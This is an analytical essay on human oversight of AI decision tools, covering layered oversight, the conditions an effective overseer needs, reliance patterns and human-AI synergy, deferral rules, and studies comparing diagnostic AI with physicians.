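The Moscow scans show a large difference between the last two, error detection and synergy. The radiologists were very good at detecting errors: they found all 45 bleeds that the tools had missed and rejected at least 289 of the 293 false alarms. Measuring synergy also means counting the 12 correct flags they dismissed, which were errors the software would not have made by itself.

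The order ranks results, not the difficulty of the person's work, so handover may be the least ambitious aim but is not necessarily the easiest to achieve. Baum and Laux cite Bainbridge's observation, in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. For example, a radiologist who has relied on software for years must read the whole queue without it when it fails.

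### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues look at the individual overseer, who in their account needs four things to be effective.

| Condition | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that changes the outcome | The overseer can only watch, as with a stop button that doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | The button works, but the overseer doesn't know when to press it |
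| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Attention drifts, as when someone watches an uneventful fleet of driverless vehicles |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | The power serves another purpose, as when a racist admissions officer overrides high rankings for applicants of colour |

The fourth condition separates an effective overseer from one who is only morally responsible. The admissions officer in the table, for example, is fully to blame for the result but does not work as a safeguard.

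Overseers can also have the wrong intentions without malice. A hiring manager may have to both invite the strongest candidates and correct the software's unfairness, and these duties conflict if the only available correction is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring overseers to justify their actions may make them pay closer attention, but if every override requires a written report, some will let a wrong output stand.

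Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it varies with the situation. Their conditions therefore apply widely, but some are harder to check than others. A hospital can test a stop button in a minute, but to find out whether its radiologists can recognize a wrong score, it has to give them scans with known answers and count how often they judge the score correctly. For a diagnostic tool, most of the value of oversight depends on the overseer's knowledge, which nobody can assess from the design.

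### One triage tool, layer by layer

Gaube and colleagues work through software that moves suspected bleeds to the top of the radiologist's queue. The table condenses their account.

| Layer | Who | What they see | What they can change | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Radiologist using the software | The scan, flag and score | The report | During the reading |
| Real-time oversight | The same radiologist | Disagreements between the software and the scan, earlier images, patient information | Ignore or override the output, get a second opinion, alert surgeons | At once |
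| Systemic oversight | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Retrain, restrict or suspend the software; change procedures | Weekly or monthly, or after an incident |
| Compliance oversight | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, patients' claims | Require retraining, restrict or withdraw approval | At scheduled audits, or after a serious incident |

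Since most of a bleed's growth happens within a day, only the radiologist can help the patient now in the scanner. But a radiologist who sees the same false alarm every night can only dismiss it and report it, not retrain the software. The safety team can have it retrained, but this happens weeks later and helps other patients. The framework's general definition has compliance officers monitoring in real time as well, but in this example they work from audits and reports.

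The systemic layer depends on the information that reaches it. In Moscow, experts checked 80 random scans a month for each tool. Suppose an update cuts a tool's sensitivity from 96% to 80% at a hospital where one scan in ten shows a bleed. The 80 scans would contain about eight bleeds. If they contained exactly eight, the chance that the tool missed none would be 72% (0.96⁸) before the update and 17% (0.8⁸) after it. A single miss would be weak evidence of a fault, because even before the update the tool would miss exactly one bleed in about a quarter of months. A committee that waited for two misses in a month would overlook the fault in about half of months.

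A log of every override would be more informative. At 20 scans a day, the hospital sees about 60 bleeds a month, and the tool's expected misses would rise from 2.4 to 12. But the log would contain only the misses that radiologists notice. If they begin to trust the software and stop looking closely, overrides will become rare and the tool will seem to the safety team to be improving. Three layers of control that depend on one person's attention protect less than three independent checks would.

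The table also gives the radiologist two roles. Baum and Laux consider this a problem, because someone who must act for the process to work is part of what needs overseeing. If no second person is available, they recommend an independent overseer at a higher layer, or a design that flags disagreements between the person and an independent benchmark. The higher-layer overseer works only if that layer has its own source of information. The monthly sample in Moscow was statistically weak, but it didn't depend on radiologists reporting their own disagreements.

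### Does "human in the loop" name a real power?

Wilson and colleagues trace part of the trouble with the phrase "in the loop" to its origins. An early diagram by Sheridan shows a control loop, in which a controller reads a machine's sensors and drives its moving parts. A human in that loop can change what the machine does next. In everyday use, keeping someone "in the loop" means giving them information, normally without needing them to do anything. A vendor can therefore use the phrase for a person who only receives notices, and customers will imagine someone at the controls.

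*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies three older uses of "human in the loop" that have since merged. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises serious actions, and in machine learning the human's responses become training data. A company that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these. Wilson and colleagues add that some laws apply only to decisions made without human involvement, which gives organisations a reason to mention a human and say no more.

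They suggest asking who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. The layered schemes cover the first four questions well. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template with separate entries for each overseer's skills, authority, signals and timing, all of which require a more specific answer than "human in the loop". When they filled it in for software that scores job interviews, they found two formally appointed overseers who could each leave a problem to the other.

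Their insulin pump example has another gap. The patient is the main real-time overseer, and the template describes the monitoring as continuous, but according to the same template, the pump often adjusts insulin while the patient sleeps. A sleeping patient has neither knowledge nor self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense until an alarm sounds, and the template lists sensor inaccuracy as one reason an alarm might fail. A designer who noticed this could add a separate sensor or a second person to alert.

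The fifth question is harder because oversight can become symbolic, as Gaube and colleagues acknowledge. Their template can show when an overseer has no power, but not when an overseer has power and doesn't use it, such as a radiologist who approves reports without reading them.

Wilson and colleagues also overstate their case in two places. They write that decision systems lack the feedback path of a control loop. The triage tool has one if overrides reach the safety team and lead to retraining, although this takes weeks. They also suggest that a human with no evident effect on decisions is probably a case of humanwashing, but if nobody has measured the effect, we can't distinguish a useless overseer from a valuable one.

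Refining the layers will not provide that measurement. The researchers who proposed the framework filled in the template themselves for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and head scans, and reported that it clarified responsibilities. They did not compare missed bleeds or bad hires with and without the layers. Agreement among the recent schemes is weaker support than it might seem, because Baum co-wrote all three papers that propose them and Laux co-wrote two.

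Levels-of-automation models have been around much longer, and their record is a reason for caution. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, share his concern that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between predicted and actual behavior.

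## Theory: when a person can improve on a model

A radiologist who can override a model can still leave patients worse off than the model alone would. To check whether this is happening, a hospital needs to know, for each case, whether the radiologist's first judgement, the model's output and the final decision were right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, builds a theory of synergy on these three facts without assuming anything about how the person or the model reaches an answer.

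### Eight reliance patterns

Each of the three facts has two possible values, which makes eight combinations, or *reliance patterns*. Each pattern has three digits, which show whether the person, the model and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 100, for example, the person was right at first but then accepted the model's wrong output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's wrong output despite available evidence against it, produces such cases.

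The table counts the patterns for two invented reviewers who judge the same 1,000 cases with the same model. For each reviewer, before seeing the model's output, the reviewer and the model are both right in 740 cases, only the reviewer is right in 60, only the model is right in 160, and neither is right in 40.

| Pattern | What happens | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Both are right, and so is the decision | 740 | 740 |
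| 110 | Both are right, but the decision is wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | The person corrects the model | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | The person gives in to a wrong output | 30 | 30 |
| 011 | The person accepts the model's correction | 120 | 144 |
| 010 | The person overturns a correct output | 40 | 16 |
| 001 | Both are wrong, but the decision is right | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | Both are wrong, and so is the decision | 40 | 40 |
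| | **Right decisions** | **890** | **914** |

Of 1,000 cases, either reviewer alone would get 800 right, and the model alone would get 900 right. With the model's help, Reviewer A gets 890 right, which is 90 more than A would alone but 10 fewer than the model would alone. Reviewer B differs only in overturning 24 fewer correct outputs, and so achieves synergy, with 914 right. A reviewer who always chose correctly between their own answer and the model's would get 960 right, because both answers are wrong in the other 40 cases.

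### What synergy requires

Let X be the truth, H the person's first judgement, A the model's output and F the final decision. Synergy means that Pr(F = X) is greater than both Pr(A = X) and Pr(H = X).

The condition becomes simpler if the final decision follows the person and the model whenever they agree, which rules out patterns 110 and 001. Counting the cases in each remaining pattern gives:

- Final decision right: 111 + 101 + 011
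- Model right: 111 + 011 + 010
- Difference: 101 − 010

The pair therefore beats the model only if the person corrects more of the model's wrong outputs than they overturn correct ones. The difference is 30 − 40 = −10 for Reviewer A and 30 − 16 = 14 for Reviewer B. The pair must also beat the person, which by the same subtraction requires 011 to exceed 100. If the model is more accurate than the person, any pair that beats the model also beats the person.

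To improve on the model, a person must be right in more than half of their overrides. Reviewer A is right in 30 of 70 overrides (43%) and Reviewer B in 30 of 46 (65%).

Reviewer A is selective, overriding the model in half of the disagreements where A's own judgment was right but in only a quarter of those where it was wrong. This would improve on the model's accuracy if the two kinds of disagreement were equally common, but the model is right in 160 of the 220. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give 850 correct decisions on average, halfway between the person's total and the model's.

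A better model makes the reviewer's task harder. Suppose an update raises the model's score to 950, leaving 20 cases where only the reviewer is right and 170 where only the model is. If the reviewer still corrects half of the 20 errors, they improve on the model only if they overturn at most 9 of the 170 correct outputs. Before the update, the limit was 29 of 160.

These counts weight all errors equally. With a miss weighted at 80 and a false alarm at 20, as for the head scans, catching one missed bleed outweighs adding three false alarms. A reviewer can therefore be wrong in most overrides and still be worth having if the few correct ones prevent the worse kind of error.

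### Broken legs and overlapping errors

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas in a 1954 book, gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening, as he does most weeks. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg can safely ignore the formula. In a *broken-leg case*, a person spots the model's error because they know a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account.

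The 60 cases that only the reviewer gets right are opportunities to improve on the model, but the reviewer also has to recognize them. Reviewer A thought 70 cases had a "broken leg", a decisive fact the model didn't account for, and was wrong about 40 of them.

The number of cases where the person is right and the model is wrong depends on how much their errors overlap. The rows of the next table differ only in that overlap. In each row, the person is right in 800 cases and the model in 900.

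| Overlap of errors (invented) | Both right | Only person right | Only model right | Both wrong | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person also makes every error the model makes | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| The two reviewers above | 740 | 60 | 160 | 40 | 960 |
| Independent errors | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 980 |
| No shared errors | 700 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the top row, the person shares all the model's errors, so even a perfect reviewer adds nothing. A more skilled person who still shared all those errors wouldn't help either. A less skilled person who is right in only 700 cases, including 90 of the 100 the model gets wrong, raises the best possible result to 990.

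The most obvious reason for a person and a model to make different errors is that they have different information. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 100, and a doctor notices a sign that is 20 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The probability of disease rises to 17%. A model using blood tests the doctor hasn't seen then gives a warning that is also 20 times as common in patients with the disease. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability is now 80%, which may be enough to justify a treatment that neither piece would have justified alone.

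But if the model based its warning on the doctor's own note about the sign, the warning adds nothing and the probability is still 17%. A doctor who mistakes it for fresh evidence will believe 80% anyway. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and work out its consequences as a model improves:

- If the model shares little information with the person, its advice helps from the start.
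- At intermediate overlap, a weak model makes the person worse, so withholding its advice is best until it improves.
- At high overlap, the advised person is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the model is good enough to replace them.

In all three situations, the model alone eventually performs best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Training could make the second assumption false. Amin and colleagues also find that the overlap stays roughly constant while a model improves, as long as it draws on the same pool of sources. A hospital that wants less overlap would therefore have to change the information available to the model or the doctor.

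Overlapping errors matter even more when nobody is sure how good the model is, as with a new model or a new use. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, look for a way of using the model's output that is guaranteed to be no worse than ignoring it, and sometimes better. This is a guarantee of augmentation, not synergy. It exists if the model's output has at least some known minimum relation to the truth, and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. With positively correlated errors, their basic model requires that

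γ < δ × (the share of the variation in the person's judgements that is noise).

Here γ is the largest covariance the person considers possible between their own errors and the model's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the model's output and the truth. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. If δ is 0.5, a forecaster whose judgements are 40% noise can tolerate a γ of up to 0.20, but one whose judgements are 10% noise can tolerate up to 0.05. The better the forecaster, the less they can safely gain from a model that makes similar mistakes.

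Byun and Wilder then compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the people's errors were positively correlated with the models' errors. Telling a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation, but didn't reliably remove it.

### Seven clinical studies and the "dominance trap"

Campagner and colleagues counted reliance patterns in seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. They found synergy in three of the studies.

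| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | AI errors corrected (101) | Correct AI outputs overturned (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| **Spinal X-rays** | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
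| **Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis** | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| **Endoscopy, colorectal lesions** | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four studies without synergy, and slightly less accurate in the three with synergy (in bold). Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, so they miss the cases where it is wrong.

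Their counts suggest instead that the four studies without synergy fell short because clinicians kept their own wrong answers. When only the AI was right, clinicians in those studies overruled it 59% to 84% of the time, compared with 23% in the colorectal study, which did achieve synergy, and 19% for the spinal X-rays. Clinicians in the four studies seldom gave in when the AI was wrong. They kept their correct answers 85% to 91% of the time, compared with only 64% in the colorectal study.

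The colitis study also fits this explanation. Clinicians overruled a correct AI 66% of the time but still ended up more accurate than the AI, because they had started out more accurate and so had fewer wrong answers to stick with.

The distinction matters because the paper recommends slowing users down, for example by having them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. The clinicians in all seven studies had already done that. If stubbornness was the problem, showing them how often they had been wrong in past disagreements would probably help more.

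Seven studies can't settle the question. Synergy appeared in both studies that used a real tool, but in only one of the five that used a simulated AI. The spinal study had the largest gain but used only 12 images.

The spinal study also breaks the rule that the final decision follows any agreement between the clinician and the AI. In 16 cases both were right and the final decision was wrong (110), and in 10 cases both were wrong and the final decision was right (001). Campagner and colleagues give a general condition that covers such cases, which requires both 101 − 010 and 011 − 100 to exceed 110 − 001, the net loss from abandoning agreements. For the spinal X-rays, the first two differences are 36 and 33, and the net loss is 6.

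### Paying for review only where it helps

Even real synergy may not justify the effort it takes. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the usual definition ignores both the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. Reviewer B, for example, adds 14 correct decisions to the model's 900 by reviewing all 1,000 cases. At five minutes each, this takes 83 hours, or about six hours per extra correct decision. Ferrario and colleagues add that two poor decision-makers can achieve synergy if they perform less badly together than either does alone.

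The alternative is to use a *deferral* rule, which sends some cases to the person and lets the model decide the rest. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) simulated people and machines with different information, and suggests that how much information they share affects whether to combine their judgements on every case or route each case to one of them.

The oldest such rule is Chow's, from a 1970 paper. Suppose a right decision has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of c. If the probability of bleeding is p, reporting a bleed has an expected loss of 1 − p, and reporting a clean scan has an expected loss of p. Chow's rule passes the scan to a person when c is lower than both. At c = 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the model decides alone when p is above 0.8 or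 below 0.2, and a person reviews everything in between. If c is above 0.5, the rule never passes a scan to a person, because one of the two reports always has an expected loss of 0.5 or less.

The same reasoning works when errors aren't equally bad. With a miss weighted at 80, a false alarm at 20 and a review at 5, the expected costs are:

- Report a clean scan: 80p, which is below 5 when p is below 0.0625
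- Report a bleed: 20(1 − p), which is below 5 when p is above 0.75
- Review: 5

Without review, the hospital would have treated the scan with a 0.30 probability of bleeding as a bleed, at an expected loss of 14. It now sends that scan to a radiologist, at a loss of 5. The range of probabilities sent for review is lopsided because dismissing a scan requires far more certainty than flagging one.

Chow's rule requires accurate probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that the rule isn't appropriate when the model has only estimated them from data, as models normally do. When a model is confident but wrong, the case never reaches the reviewer, so the reviewer's skill can't help. The TikTok classifiers had this problem, especially those trained on a language model's labels.

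The rule also assigns the same penalty to every review, as if the person were equally good at every case. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* that a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the expert. If a scan is too blurred for either the model or a radiologist to interpret, sending it to the radiologist takes time without improving the decision.

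### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed price with the expected loss from the person's own errors on each case. They called the method *learning to defer*, and proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's loss never varies. If all errors are equally bad and review is free, the best rule is to defer when

Pr(the person is right on this case) ≥ Pr(the model's most likely answer is right).

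Learning to defer can reverse the choices made by Chow's rule. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its reading of a faint bleed, and radiologists are right about such scans 60% of the time. At c = 0.2, Chow's rule sends the scan to a radiologist, who is more likely to get it wrong. On a scan taken after surgery, the model has 90% confidence and radiologists are right 97% of the time, but Chow's rule leaves the decision to the model. Learning to defer would leave the first scan to the model and send the second to a radiologist. Madras and colleagues give the example of melanomas without pigment. A model may have low confidence because it is bad at detecting them, but if the doctor is even worse, the model should still decide.

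The method can also reduce unfairness. If a doctor is more biased against a group of patients than the model is, the model should defer to the doctor less often for that group. Madras and colleagues found that deferral made systems more accurate and less biased, though they tested it with simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to get.

To learn such a rule, a developer needs past cases with both the person's decision and the right answer, which may have to come from other experts. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) describes chest X-rays with one radiologist's decision and a right answer set by a consensus of three or more others. Its version also lets a hospital cap the share of cases deferred to a person. Cancer screening programmes face a similar choice when they use AI to decide which scans need a second reader.

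However, deferral handles broken-leg cases badly, because the deferral rule uses only the data the model has. It can learn that radiologists do better on scans taken after surgery, if the record mentions the surgery. But if the emergency doctor has just phoned to say that the patient takes blood thinners, nothing in the model's data shows that the radiologist now knows more. The model may then decide the case alone, and the radiologist never uses the information. A person who reviews every case can act on such a call, but this requires more reviews than deferral does.

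### No free lunch

A hospital that ignores past data and follows whoever is more confident can go wrong, as the next table shows. Both the radiologist and the model are calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the actual frequencies. Each gives a 0.80 probability of bleeding to 150 scans, of which 120 show bleeding (80%), and a 0.25 probability to 40 scans, of which 10 do (25%).

| Scans (invented) | Radiologist's probability | Model's probability | Truth | Radiologist alone | Model alone | More confident of the two |
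|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Bleed | Right | Right | Right |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | Clean | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | Clean | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Bleed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Total right, of 190** | | | | **150** | **150** | **120** |

The combined rule does worse than either the person or the model alone. Averaging the probabilities fails in the same way, because it gives 0.525 on the disputed scans and so also classifies them as bleeds.

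*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two or more parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no does worse than the least accurate party on some set of cases, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

The theorem leaves synergy possible, but calibration alone cannot guarantee it. Someone with records of the radiologist's and the model's past probabilities would notice that every disputed scan was clean. They could then flag only the scans that both call a bleed, and be right on 180 of the 190. At another hospital, the disputed scans might all show bleeding even though the radiologist and the model were just as well calibrated, and the same rule would miss all of those bleeds. A hospital therefore needs either joint records of this kind or good reason to think the two err independently.

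The one exception is when a calibrated person gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They are never wrong in those cases, so the rule can always follow them. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. A broken leg is a very clear example. But 95% confidence isn't enough, because the other party may know better in exactly those cases.

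### Good rules can be hard to compute

Even with joint data, the best rule can be hard to find. Mozannar and colleagues studied a simple form of learning to defer, in which the model and the deferral rule each divide cases into two groups with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. They proved that even when some pair of lines makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. When there is no person to take into account, a perfect line is easy to find if one exists.

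In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for a design in which software narrows the possible answers to a shortlist and the expert must choose from it. Campagner and colleagues describe the result as being about deferral, which is a different design. In one of De Toni and colleagues' examples, three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert never confuses the second with the third but often mistakes either for the first. With all three on the list, the expert is right 49% of the time. Removing the most likely answer raises this to 60%, because the expert then always recognises the other two.

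The best shortlist thus depends on how a particular expert gets confused, and with 20 possible answers there are over a million shortlists to choose from. De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Even finding one that is reasonably close to the best is hard in the worst case.

Both results concern worst cases, and neither should deter a hospital. In simulations, De Toni and colleagues' simple method, which builds a shortlist one answer at a time, found nearly the best list. Mozannar and colleagues solved moderately large problems exactly and offer a faster approximation for larger ones. The bigger obstacle in practice is probably a shortage of cases that have both an expert's decision and a reliable answer.

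### How real reviewers differ from the assumed ones

Standard learning to defer assumes that a person is equally likely to be right about a given scan at any hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly passed as healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 17 to 28 per 100 healthy cases. A rule based on the radiologists' average performance would defer to them too often in the late morning and too rarely in the early morning.

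Mou and colleagues made the deferral rule depend on whether the person's recent decisions were right. This improved accuracy on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though the experts were simulated. The rule can learn about the person only from deferred cases, and only after someone has checked the answers, which could take days for a scan.

Deferral can itself cause the decline. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), simulated experts warm up at first and then tire with each case they receive, but not with cases the model handles. Sending a tiring radiologist another doubtful scan lowers their accuracy on the scans that follow, so the best rule has to account for those later scans too. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds that experts aren't always available. The best radiologist for a scan may work days, so a rule also needs to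 choose among those on shift at night.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that what people were told about a deferred case significantly changed their accuracy. Its experiments used real wildlife conservation data and a system that deferred to people when the AI was unreliable. They varied whether people saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew that the system had deferred the case. A developer who measures radiologists' accuracy on ordinary scans therefore can't assume that it will be the same on scans marked "the system was unsure".

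Identifying the reliance patterns requires a first judgement that the person makes before seeing the model's output. Many hospitals show the score and the scan together, so there is no first judgement to record. A log would show that the radiologist agreed with the model, but not whether they reached the same conclusion independently or abandoned a correct judgement of their own.

The patterns also require the truth, and in bail cases the selective labels problem makes some overrides impossible to classify.

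## Head-to-head tests: which judgements experts still make better

Head-to-head tests give experts and models the same cases, without letting either see the other's answers, to measure how often each is right alone. A hospital needs to know this before it can predict whether a doctor will improve on a model. In one 2026 test, an AI system diagnosed difficult cases correctly more than twice as often as general physicians. But in another test that year, models did little better than chance at choosing between research proposals.

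### Diagnosis by question and answer

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors discussing a case. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the group's work. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) describes the test cases as 304 difficult ones from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency admissions.

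Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, explain the procedure for the journal cases:

1. The physician or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.
3. A language model with the full case file replies. It releases only what a doctor could have learned from that question or test, and turns down vague requests. If the file has no result for a test, it invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test led nowhere.
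4. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

Physicians checked 508 of the replies in step 3 and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

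*顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), retells one case from the paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, used several tests to check for a nerve disorder and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

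Even with a lead this large, a physician might be able to improve on MAI-DxO, since the averages don't show which cases each got right. But it would be hard. If their errors were independent, only the physician would be right in about 6 of 100 journal cases, and only MAI-DxO in about 53. The physician would have to pick out those 6 while accepting MAI-DxO's diagnosis in nearly all of the 53.

### What the simulation leaves out

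Access to references alone raised the physicians' scores by 14 percentage points, so the rules of a test can matter a great deal. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues barred their 21 physicians from searching the web because the journal cases and their answers are online. Those physicians averaged 20% and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They also worked alone, whereas a hospital would probably refer such a puzzling patient to specialists. Microsoft's 2026 comparison didn't include specialist teams either.

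This comparison understates what the medical profession can do, but it may still be the right one for human oversight, since the person checking MAI-DxO's diagnoses could be a general physician on a night shift.

The simulated patient made the work easier for both sides by answering every question promptly and truthfully. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about this, the simulated patient admitted it, and MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795. The underlying model alone ordered $3,431 of tests and got the diagnosis wrong. A real patient might have denied drinking anything, which would have given the advantage to a doctor who noticed an empty bottle by the bed.

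None of the journal cases involved a healthy patient, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose a system detects 90% of serious illnesses but also diagnoses a serious illness in 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 clinic patients, 10 of them seriously ill, it would correctly diagnose 9 and wrongly diagnose about 50. Testing it only on sick patients would reveal the 90% detection rate but not the false alarms. MAI-DxO's lead over physicians was 47 percentage points on the journal cases and 34 on the more typical emergency cases, and it could be smaller still for everyday complaints.

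The study may also understate current AI. Its best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, as the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. That should show how much the truthful patient and the unusual cases contributed to MAI-DxO's lead.

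### Real emergency records

Brodeur and colleagues, also in *Science* in 2026, tested OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, in a study that included cases from a real emergency department. The model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The lead is much smaller than MAI-DxO's, but the model was older and the cases and scoring differed, so little can be concluded from the difference.

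The study used only text, while doctors at work also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues, as The Public's Radio reports in *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. Somebody had already examined each patient and decided what to write down. Sumant Ranji, who directs the CODEX centre at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in its *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that clinicians are still better at that earlier work, drawing out a diagnosis from incomplete and unstructured information. This is an expert's opinion, but a test that starts from a written record can't refute it.

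Researchers disagree about how useful models are at the start of a case. Based on the o1 results, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that a model's second opinion may help most early on, when doctors have little information, though only as a supplement until further trials are done. But Rao and colleagues found that models were good at the final diagnosis and worse at listing the possible ones (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). According to M3 Global Research, the models tended to settle on an answer too soon when several were possible.

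Settling too soon on a list of possible diagnoses is dangerous in an emergency department, where a doctor may stop looking for a disease that isn't on the list. However, Rao and colleagues compared the same models on two tasks, so their results don't show that physicians write better lists. Better design also seems to help models avoid settling too soon. In cases where MAI-DxO and its underlying model disagreed, Nori and colleagues found that MAI-DxO often looked for contrary evidence and revised its initial diagnosis, while the model alone kept its initial diagnosis.

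### Choosing between research proposals

Unlike a diagnosis, a judgement about which research project is worth doing can't be checked against a published answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose between two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With only 92 pairs, 60% (55 labels) is barely distinguishable from guessing, since coin tosses would match between 37 and 55 labels about 95% of the time. The gap of about 16 labels between this result and the human estimate is harder to explain by luck.

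Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, November 2026). Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small to show that newer models are worse, but the results give no sign that they have improved.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found weak research judgement in language model agents. It gave them the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in that area published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human researchers. They found general directions more easily than concrete approaches. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap, and models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did.

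*rTaste* (2026) gave agents a new paper and had them propose five inexpensive experiments, predict the results and choose among them. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. But three language models audited the results, so the finding depends partly on the kind of judgement that TASTE found to be weak.

### Three reasons to involve a person

A hospital may need a person because the model makes worse judgements, because it lacks information the person has, or because the question has no agreed right answer. A test score may not show which of these reasons applies.

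In the scurvy case, GPT-5 could have requested every fact that MAI-DxO used, but it investigated the wrong disease. A stronger model or a better design can directly fix this error of judgement.

Suppose another patient faints after taking a neighbour's heart tablets, and tells only the night nurse, who forgets to write it down. A stronger model that reads the patient's record has no more information than a weaker one. It might find out by asking about borrowed tablets, but only if the hospital lets it talk to the patient and the patient answers honestly.

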